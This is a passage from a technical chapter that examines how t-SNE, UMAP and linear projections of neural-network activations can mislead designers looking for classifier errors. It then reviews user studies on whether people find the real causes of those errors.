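For example, suppose vectors are 1 apart if they belong to the same group and 3 apart if they belong to different groups. The silhouette, which compares distances within and between groups, is $(3-1)/3 = 0.67$. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to $\sqrt{101} = 10.05$ and $\sqrt{109} = 10.44$, and the silhouette falls to 0.04. The groups now barely differ, but the t-SNE plot shows them as clearly as before.

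Something like this can happen in real data if each input has its own peculiarities. For example, if each input has an extra coordinate that is $\sqrt{50}$ for that input and 0 for all others, every squared distance grows by 100. The t-SNE plot then shows only the structure the inputs share. Bergam and colleagues accept that this may be useful for filtering out noise. It becomes a problem when a designer takes a wide gap in the plot as a sign that the network treats two kinds of input very differently.

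They also took 200 vectors equally distant from one another and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. t-SNE produced strikingly different drawings depending on the changes. UMAP was extremely unstable on the same data, although its similarities don't have exactly the property above.

The activations of a well-trained network are usually less likely to produce a misleading projection, because vectors of different classes are much farther apart than vectors of the same class. But the distances within a class may be nearly equal, so a designer has more reason to doubt a split inside one class than a gap between two.

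A single input can also hide groups in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues took 400 vectors in 2,000 dimensions that formed two groups, and added one vector at the overall average. The new vector was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two groups disappeared from the t-SNE plot. PCA still showed the groups, and the UMAP plot changed much less when a single vector was added. The effect was weaker on a collection of 2,225 news articles, where it took 220 added vectors to halve the silhouette score of the topics on the plot.

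### Extreme inputs that look ordinary

t-SNE gives every vector a minimum weight, however far away it is, and this also pulls the points of unusual inputs towards the rest. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those points. They prove that in a finished t-SNE plot with many points this ratio can't exceed about 3.3, even if it is a million in the data. In their experiments it was rarely above 0.2.

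In a test on 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, but t-SNE mixed them with the rest. A t-SNE plot of a classifier's activations could similarly place a photograph unlike anything in the training data at the edge of an ordinary class, or inside it. The distance from each activation vector to its nearest neighbour is a better way to find such inputs than the plot.

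*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this, since it lists finding outliers among the tasks for which t-SNE and UMAP are suitable. It relies mainly on a user study in which people found outliers more accurately with these methods than with PCA. The disagreement is partly about the word "outlier", which Jeon and colleagues use for a point that doesn't belong to a nearby group and Bergam and colleagues use for one that is far from everything. t-SNE can be good at showing the first kind and still hide the second. A visual outlier in a coloured projection isn't quite the same as either, since it may lie deep inside a group of the wrong class.

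### What designers read off the drawings

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis tools and sorted their uses of projections into seven tasks. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for judging distances between points, distances between clusters, the density of clusters or how separate the classes are. PCA and similar methods do better on these last four tasks. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31, often for one of those four tasks. 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

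Many designers use a coloured projection to judge how separate the classes are. According to Jeon and colleagues, t-SNE and UMAP show well how much classes mix but exaggerate the distance between them. A confusion zone is therefore more reliable than the width of the gap beside it.

The review counts a use as misuse when the method doesn't suit the task. It doesn't establish how many of the papers drew false conclusions, and careful teams may have checked their findings in other ways. The problem may also be less common elsewhere. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that papers in biology, chemistry, physics and business used linear methods like PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP, though it also found practices that could lead to spurious interpretations.

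More worryingly, eight of the 12 regular users of projections who were interviewed had tuned the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get a drawing that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four had done so without understanding what the settings do. Someone who tries 20 settings and keeps the clearest drawing has selected for separation, so they can't treat the separation as a finding.

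### Why separation is better evidence than mixing

According to Rauber and colleagues, clear separation between classes in a projection implies that the classification task is easy, but unclear separation doesn't necessarily imply that it is hard.

A projection can show two classes mixed together even when the layer's activations separate them. Suppose one neuron outputs 0 for cats and 1 for dogs, while hundreds of others respond to posture and background. Between two random images, these other neurons contribute a squared distance of 40 to 60. The neuron that distinguishes the animals adds at most 1, so it hardly affects which images are neighbours, and the projection shows cats and dogs mixed. An output layer that used only that neuron would still classify every image correctly. A designer who sees a confusion zone should train a simple classifier on the activations, as Hoyt and Owen did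 for each layer, before concluding that the layer lacks the features needed to tell the classes apart.

The first half is plausible because t-SNE places the points without using the labels, and it remains plausible even though the gaps are exaggerated. In the example with distances of 10.05 and 10.44, every vector's nearest neighbours still belong to its own group, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would make no errors.

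Clear separation between groups in a projection does not guarantee that the classifier makes few errors. An overfitted network can separate its training images cleanly, and a small subclass with many errors can sit inside a well-separated group without changing its outline. Separation shows that the task is easy for most of the projected inputs, but a designer looking for errors is interested in the rest.

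### Counting neighbours in activation space

For a single point, the most direct check is to ignore the drawing and find the nearest activation vectors. Suppose an image labelled 3 appears among the 5s in a projection of 2,000 test images. The designer calculates the distance from its vector to the other 1,999, takes the ten closest, and counts their classes. Here are three possible results:

| Ten nearest neighbours | 3s | 5s | 8s | Images also among the ten nearest on the plane |
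|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the plane | 2 | 8 | 0 | |
| In activation space, result A | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In activation space, result B | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| In activation space, result C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With result A, the outlier is an artifact of the projection, so its position needs no explanation. With result B, the image really lies among the 5s. With result C, the image lies where three classes meet, but the projection makes it look like a confusion of only two.

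The last column matters even when the class counts agree. With result B, four of the ten images closest to the point on the plane are not among its ten nearest neighbours in activation space. To see what the 3 resembles, a designer should look at those ten neighbours instead.

The same comparison works for groups. For a suspected group of errors, the designer can count how many of each error's nearest neighbours in activation space are also errors. This can find groups that the projection has scattered, since nobody has to notice them in the projection first.

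The check doesn't measure how strongly the groups are separated, because adding a constant to all squared distances leaves the order of the neighbours, and therefore the counts, unchanged. The designer should also look at the distances themselves. If the ten nearest vectors are about 10.05 away and a typical vector of another class is 10.44 away, being a neighbour means very little.

The count also depends on the measure of distance. t-SNE normally uses straight-line distance, so counting with the same measure tests whether the drawing is faithful to it. But the output layer may give some neurons far more weight than others, so two vectors can be far apart and still produce nearly the same output if they differ only in neurons with almost no weight. Repeating the count with 5 and 30 neighbours, and with a different measure of distance, shows whether the result depends on these choices.

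### Can a quality score establish that a pattern is real?

Trustworthiness and continuity turn this kind of check into a score for the whole projection. Let $A_i$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in activation space, and $B_i$ its $k$ nearest neighbours on the plane. Machado dos Reis gives these formulas, with $n$ for the number of inputs:

$$T = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{2}{k(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{j \in B_i \setminus A_i} \left(r(i,j) - k\right)$$

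$$K = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{2}{k(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{j \in A_i \setminus B_i} \left(\hat{r}(i,j) - k\right)$$

Trustworthiness, $T$, penalises false neighbours. For each input $i$, the sum runs over the inputs $j$ that are among its $k$ nearest on the plane but not in activation space, and $r(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ by distance from $i$ in activation space. Continuity, $K$, penalises missing neighbours in the same way, using the rank $\hat{r}(i,j)$ on the plane. The fraction in front scales both scores so that 1 means no errors and 0 is the worst possible score.

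The 3 with result A has nine false neighbours among its ten on the plane. If these nine rank 510th on average in activation space, the inner sum is $9 \times 500 = 4{,}500$. With $n = 2{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the largest possible sum is 19,845, so the point's trustworthiness is $1 - 4{,}500/19{,}845$, or 0.77. This lowers the average over all 2,000 points by only about 0.0001, so a projection can have an excellent score and still misplace the point the designer wants to explain.

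Rauber and colleagues acknowledge that projections can mislead. They recommend computing quality metrics for the whole projection and for parts of it, and discarding the parts that score poorly. They write that the patterns in a high-quality projection, or in a high-quality part of one, are actually present in the data and can be relied on.

Machado dos Reis argues that the second step doesn't follow. He compares quality metrics to summary statistics, such as the average and standard deviation, which can be identical for data sets that look nothing alike. A low score is a good reason to reject a projection, but a high score doesn't establish that its patterns are real. The disagreement is within one research group. Alexandru Telea co-wrote the paper by Rauber and colleagues, supervised the thesis, and co-wrote the paper behind this chapter.

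To support the argument, Machado dos Reis built projections that are deliberately bad but score well:

1. Draw the data with t-SNE and calculate the chosen metric for each point.
2. Train a neural network to predict that score from an input and its position on the plane.
3. Train a second network to place the inputs. For the first ten passes through the data it also has to imitate the t-SNE drawing, and afterwards it is free to move the points wherever the predicted score is higher.

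He tried this on smartphone sensor recordings labelled with six human activities. When he targeted trustworthiness or continuity, the points collapsed towards a corner of the drawing and the classes were poorly separated. Yet trustworthiness was only 0.02 lower than for the original t-SNE drawing, and continuity only 0.01 lower. Another metric, the proportion of neighbours the two spaces share, was harder to manipulate and fell by almost 0.2. Machado dos Reis then adjusted the fake drawings to include the kinds of shapes people expect in a good projection.

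Unlike t-SNE, the method that made these drawings searches for ways to cheat the metrics. The drawings prove that a meaningless pattern can score high, but not that this is common. Hand-tuning is common, though, and it is a milder version of the same search.

Ordinary projections are also likely to create patterns that aren't in the data. Machado dos Reis points out that t-SNE tends to fill a rough circle with evenly spaced groups whatever the data, while UMAP tends to draw tight groups with wide gaps. On pictures of clothing, t-SNE clearly separated two classes that another method, Isomap, drew on top of each other. Metrics based on a few nearest neighbours aren't designed to detect errors in the shape or spacing of a whole group.

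The split between dark and light digits matches a visible property of the images, which is better evidence for the split than any score for the whole drawing.

### Repeated runs

An outlier or split that is an accident of the starting positions should disappear in some runs. A designer can run t-SNE from ten random starts at each of three perplexities, then count the runs in which most of the outlier's neighbours belong to another class. An outlier that appears in 28 of the 30 runs is much less likely to be an accident than one that appears in 9.

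But agreement between runs doesn't prove that a pattern is real. t-SNE exaggerates gaps and pulls in distant inputs every time, so repeating the run doesn't remove these distortions. Jeon and colleagues mention research that recommends starting t-SNE and UMAP from a PCA projection instead of random positions. This can make the result more faithful, but it also makes the runs agree because they all start from the same positions.

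A pattern can be real even when some projections don't show it. COIL20 is a collection of photographs of 20 objects, each rotated through a full circle on a turntable, so we would expect each object's images to form a ring. In the drawings Machado dos Reis describes, t-SNE, UMAP and Isomap show rings, but PCA doesn't, and neither does t-SNE at some perplexities. He therefore doubts that the rings exist in the data, but PCA may miss them because it has only two directions for all 20 objects.

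### Linear views and the Grand Tour

A linear view, such as a PCA plot, never moves vectors further apart, so two groups that are 3 apart in the view are at least 3 apart in activation space. But groups that overlap in the view may still be separate in activation space, along a direction that the view leaves out.

The Grand Tour deals with this by showing many linear views as a smooth animation. The designer watches for moments when a suspected group separates from the rest. If t-SNE splits two groups and some view in the tour also shows a clear gap between them, the split can't be an artifact of t-SNE.

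With many dimensions, though, the designer may wait a very long time for a view that separates the groups. Suppose two groups are 10 apart in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and the vectors of each group vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. In a random view, the centres of the groups are typically only about 0.4 apart, so the groups overlap heavily. It helps to reduce the vectors with PCA first or to choose the views deliberately. Hoyt and Owen use their class-specific directions to choose views.

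A designer who searches for a projection that separates two groups of inputs may find one by chance. If we colour each of 2,000 vectors red or blue at random, there is about an even chance that some direction in their 1,000-dimensional space separates the colours perfectly. The designer should therefore find the direction using half of the inputs and check whether it also separates the groups in the other half.

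### Inspecting individual points and decision boundaries

*t-viSNE* (2020) describes an interactive tool for examining a t-SNE drawing point by point. For each point, the designer can see how crowded its surroundings are in the original space, which the drawing itself hides, and how much of the remaining mismatch it accounts for:

$$C_i = \sum_{j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

A high $C_i$ indicates that t-SNE could not place the point well. A point with a low $C_i$ can still have false neighbours, because dissimilar inputs nearby add almost nothing to the sum. To find out whether it does, the designer has to count its neighbours in activation space.

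DeepVisualInsight, a tool for following a classifier through training, trains one network to place activation vectors on the plane and another to turn any position on the plane back into a vector. The classifier can then predict a class for every position, which the tool shows as the background colour. The tool also creates vectors close to the classifier's decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes, and trains the projection to keep them close to the boundaries on the plane. Two inputs with similar vectors but different predictions should then lie on opposite sides of a visible line, which t-SNE doesn't draw.

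The map helps a designer see which inputs are close to being classified differently. It is less useful for explaining why, because the tool builds the map so that a 3 misclassified as a 5 lies in the region for 5s. The background can also be misleading. Machado dos Reis cites evidence that existing maps of this kind cover only a surface within the original space, and argues that they make a classifier's behaviour look simpler than it is. A point may look far from every boundary on the map even though a small change to its activation vector, in a direction the map doesn't contain, would change the predicted class. The designer can test this by making small changes to the vector and running the output layer again.

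## Do designers who use projections find real causes and fix them?

Even a faithful projection helps only if the designer draws the right conclusion from it. Success stories about projections usually include three claims: people noticed a pattern, they explained it correctly, and acting on the explanation improved the network. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. The Sobel filter raised accuracy on SVHN, although nobody has shown that mixed polarity caused the errors. Sohoni and colleagues knew which skin lesions their network handled badly, but retraining with that knowledge didn't help.

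| Claim | Study that can support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| People notice a pattern | Watch people use the projection, and give a comparison group the same inputs without it | The tool's developers point out a pattern themselves |
| Their explanation is correct | Check on new inputs that errors follow the suspected trait, then change only that trait | Users feel confident, or an expert finds the explanation plausible |
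| Acting on it improves the network | Retrain several times with and without the change, and compare accuracy on new data | A user proposes a change |

An explanation covers both where a network fails and why. Suppose a designer thinks a network misses broccoli on pizza because the pieces are small. The designer can test whether the network often misses broccoli on pizza by counting its errors on new photographs. To test whether size is the cause, the designer needs photographs that differ only in the size of the pieces.

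### What four people saw in maps of activations

*Concept splatters* (Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner, 2022) describes a tool for projections with too many points and classes to read directly. The tool uses UMAP to plot the activations of the last hidden layer, and outlines the regions where images of one category, such as "organism", are dense. Users can open a category to see its subcategories, or circle any region to see example images from it.

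Four people tried the tool. A doctoral student in data science, a senior researcher in multimedia retrieval and a professional science communicator explored 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 1,000 labels. A postdoctoral plant scientist, who had no special knowledge of machine learning, explored photographs of 17 kinds of flower. After a demonstration, all four explored freely and thought aloud. The sessions lasted 45 minutes on average, and nobody gave the participants a particular error to explain.

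The science communicator found a small, separate group of images showing people holding fish. The multimedia researcher found wrongly labelled images where cats and dogs overlapped in the projection, and pictures of objects that also contained an animal or a person, so more than one label could be right. Participants also suggested why the network confused some classes. Whales, sea lions and megaliths might share a texture, for example, and a coil can look like a snail. The plant scientist thought the network sometimes relied too much on colour and camera angle and too little on the arrangement of the blossoms.

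Grossmann and colleagues conclude that users could effectively discover spurious learning strategies, ambiguous labels and reasons for potential confusion. The evidence is strongest for ambiguous labels, because anyone can see that a picture contains both a dog and a sofa. For the tench, a fish, the participant saw only that the pictures of held fish form a group. Earlier research found that networks recognise tench by the hands holding them, but the group could look the same if this network detected the hands without needing them. When Plumb and colleagues tested a network on new photographs, it did almost as well on tench in nets as on tench in people's hands.

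A user can easily misread a network's training history. The plant scientist felt confident that the network had learned to separate the flowers rather well, but it had been trained on ImageNet, which lacks 16 of the 17 kinds. The separation was a by-product of features learned for other objects. If the network did rely too much on colour, the reason may be that nobody had trained it on most of these flowers.

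Grossmann and colleagues had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the participants would have noticed the same things in an ordinary projection or a list of errors. They didn't test the explanations or retrain a network, and they call for controlled studies of how each part of the tool helps. The only correction they report during the sessions fixed a mistake that the plant scientist had spotted in the tool's own plant taxonomy.

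Grossmann and colleagues also measured, for each of the ten classes of Fashion-MNIST, the share of images that lie closer to their own class average than to another's. Classes with a higher share tended to have higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.85 in the two-dimensional projection and 0.91 in activation space. A designer can therefore expect more errors where classes overlap, at least on simple data like these, but the calculation doesn't test whether people understand why the classes overlap.

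### Are people's hypotheses correct?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, checked whether people correctly describe where a network fails. They trained a network to detect objects in COCO photographs and studied its errors on airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They counted a photograph as an error if the network missed the object in it. None of the errors came from deliberately planted weaknesses.

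For each object, the study used four groups of images from PlaneSpot, four from Domino and, as a baseline, four random selections of misclassified images, for a total of 60 groups. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 groups, without being told which method had produced each one. They saw the top 20 images of each group, with the errors marked. For each group, they wrote a hypothesis describing the kind of image on which the network does badly, selected the images that matched it, and rated how hard the group was to describe. Three students saw each group, so there were 180 hypotheses.

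To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to search for photographs that matched the description and confirmed up to 40 of them by eye. They then compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked as most typical of the object. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matching photographs. They found enough matching photographs (at least 15) to test 136 of the hypotheses.

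| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Standard error (points) | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 | 12.9 |

Domino was clearly better than looking at random errors. PlaneSpot's lead over them was 14 points, with a standard error of about 10 points, so it could be chance. PlaneSpot clusters a projection of the network's own activations, while Domino uses CLIP embeddings, so the method closest to what a designer does with a projection has no proven advantage over looking at random errors.

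The students saw a fixed grid of images, though, not the projection itself, so they couldn't compare a group with its neighbours. Several said they would have liked to see the network's performance on more images, which an interactive projection would have allowed. That might have led them to better hypotheses or just given them more accidental patterns to choose from.

The percentages also depend on which photographs Johnson and colleagues used for comparison. For example, the network found broccoli in 88% of the typical photographs but in only 58% of all the test photographs that contained it. If it finds broccoli in 60% of the photographs that match a description, the hypothesis counts as correct when compared with the typical photographs but wrong when compared with all of them. They preferred the typical ones because CLIP tends to retrieve clear views of an object, and probably does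 so for the matching photographs too. When they compared with all the photographs instead, fewer hypotheses were correct, but their main findings held.

Using CLIP for the check may also have favoured Domino. A description of images that are similar by CLIP's measure may be easier for CLIP to match with more images of the same sort. The photographs for the check also came from the test images that the algorithms had searched, so the students may already have seen some of them. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how often people are right.

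A description can fit a group very well and still be wrong about the network, which is the most useful finding for a designer. The number of images that matched a description barely correlated with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about groups from the two algorithms.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms tend to select errors, as in the earlier example of zebras with people. If an algorithm returns mostly the photographs of broccoli on pizza that the network misclassifies, the description "broccoli on pizza" fits the whole group, even though the network may do reasonably well on such photographs in general. A designer who brushes only the errors in a projection makes the same selection by hand.

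People also described the same group differently. For the groups from the two algorithms, all three students gave equivalent descriptions in only 25% of cases, and all three disagreed in 30%. By contrast, seven of the nine students who tested *ChannelExplorer* picked the same photograph of a white shark as confusing. It may be easier to agree on which image looks odd than on what 20 images have in common. Asking several people to describe a suspicious group would at least give the designer more than one hypothesis to test.

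Even Domino's 73% refers only to where the network fails. The students didn't have to explain why it fails, and Johnson and colleagues didn't use the hypotheses to improve the network.

### How researchers evaluate their tools

Few researchers check the hypotheses that their tools produce. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined 52 papers on interactive visual tools for machine learning, including ActiVis and the tool of Alsallakh and colleagues. They chose only papers that explain how people could use the tool to change part of a machine-learning system, so it is fair to ask whether those changes worked.

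All 52 papers contain some form of case study in which someone uses the tool and draws conclusions. In 42 papers, these conclusions suggest an action, but in only 27 does anyone carry one out. Nineteen papers describe or measure an action's effect, usually on accuracy. Only eight measure how well users perform with the tool, for example how quickly or accurately they complete a task.

Subramonyam and Hullman also object to the choice of users and examples. Many papers rely on a few experts, and sometimes the same experts help to design the tool and then judge it. Papers also commonly use well-known data sets, where a tool may seem successful because it shows a pattern that researchers already knew about. Papers rarely report how long it took to find a good example. If researchers analysed 20 networks and reported only the two in which the tool was useful, readers would see two successes and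 no failures. Such examples show that a tool can help, but not that experts do better on average with it than without it.

The counts are only a rough guide to the field. Subramonyam and Hullman selected 52 of the 76 papers that met their conditions, and for most of the 52, only one of them did the detailed coding. A tool may also work well even if its developers never measured its effect.

A larger survey, *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023), found a similar lack of measurement. Of the 67 interactive systems for explaining neural networks that it reviewed, 24 had no evaluation beyond usage scenarios, in which the authors demonstrate the system themselves. Only five had a user study with quantitative results.

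La Rosa and colleagues also note that only six systems support verification as well as exploration. In 37 of the 67 systems, users can examine the data and the network but can't change either. Such tools make it easy to form a hypothesis but leave the harder work of testing it to the user. For example, someone who suspects that a dark border beside a digit is causing errors would need other software to paint over the border and run the network again.

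La Rosa and colleagues nevertheless call the advantages of these systems undeniable and say the systems help experts correct networks' failures. Five quantitative user studies are weak support for such a strong claim. The survey also can't show how often corrections succeed, because it left out work focused on monitoring and improving a network's performance.

### Is it enough to produce hypotheses?

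Developers of these tools can reply that exploration is meant to produce hypotheses, and that testing them is a separate job. Subramonyam and Hullman largely agree. They accept case studies meant to find new ways of showing what happens in a network and to report the lessons learned. But they object that papers often go further and use a case study to claim that a tool improves networks.

The reply is reasonable about repairs. A correct hypothesis may not lead to a better network, for instance because the images are hard to tell apart or because nobody can collect more of them, and it would be unfair to blame the projection for that.

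We can also judge a tool by how often its hypotheses are correct, without repairing anything. If testing one hypothesis takes a day, then at the rates Johnson and colleagues found, a designer would need about 2.9 days per correct hypothesis when starting from random errors, 2.0 days with PlaneSpot and 1.4 days with Domino. By this measure, a tool whose hypotheses were correct less than 35% of the time would be worse than starting from random errors, even if the hypotheses sounded convincing.

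One important discovery can be worth many failed tests, so a low success rate doesn't make projections useless. The science communicator in the study by Grossmann and colleagues said that the tool reveals possible confusions he would never have thought of, such as between some fish and airplanes that look very similar. A paper can therefore make a good case for exploration without reporting a repair, but it still needs a comparison group. Researchers could give one group of designers a projection and another group a list of errors, test all their hypotheses, and count the confirmed problems that only one group found.

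### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Some recent evaluations still measure opinions. *HiBug2* reports that all four participants in its user study preferred the tool to its predecessor on every criterion, including the practical value of the groups for debugging and improving a network, but the participants only stated a preference. *VibE* (2025), which describes a tool for analysing errors in subgroups, reports that seeing how a subgroup's results differ from the rest made users more confident in their analysis, which helps only if the analysis is correct. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, students found PlaneSpot's groups significantly easier to describe than random errors, but the gain in correct hypotheses could be due to chance.

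*Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) measured how accurately eight graduate students completed tasks with two tools for examining object detectors, and how much mental effort they needed. It found substantial differences between the tools on both measures, but it did not test either tool as a projection. The original sample size calculation was also wrong, and the corrected one called for more than eight participants.

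*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) is closer to how designers use projections, because it tests a method that shows people selected neighbours of an input. Non-experts judged whether the network had classified the input correctly, and those who saw neighbours chosen by the new method were more accurate than those who saw another type of explanation (p = 0.008). This is good evidence that suitable neighbours can help people recognise an error. However, a designer with labelled test data already knows which inputs were misclassified and needs to find out why.

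In the interviews in *From Attribution to Action* (2026), practitioners first see only attributions, which estimate how much different features contributed to an output. They can then use activation steering, which changes the network's activations to show the effect on the output. This lets them test suspicions they could previously only state. Because everyone uses attributions first, practice could account for some of any change in their reasoning.

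*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses people's judgments to repair concept-based networks like those that CB-SLICE analyses. In six sessions, computer science students marked the concepts they considered spurious in networks trained on Waterbirds and MetaShift. Researchers already know that the background is the misleading property in these data sets, so they can check whether the students marked the right concepts. Showing that the students' choices matter would require a network retrained without the marked concepts to do better on new images than one retrained without the same number of randomly chosen concepts.
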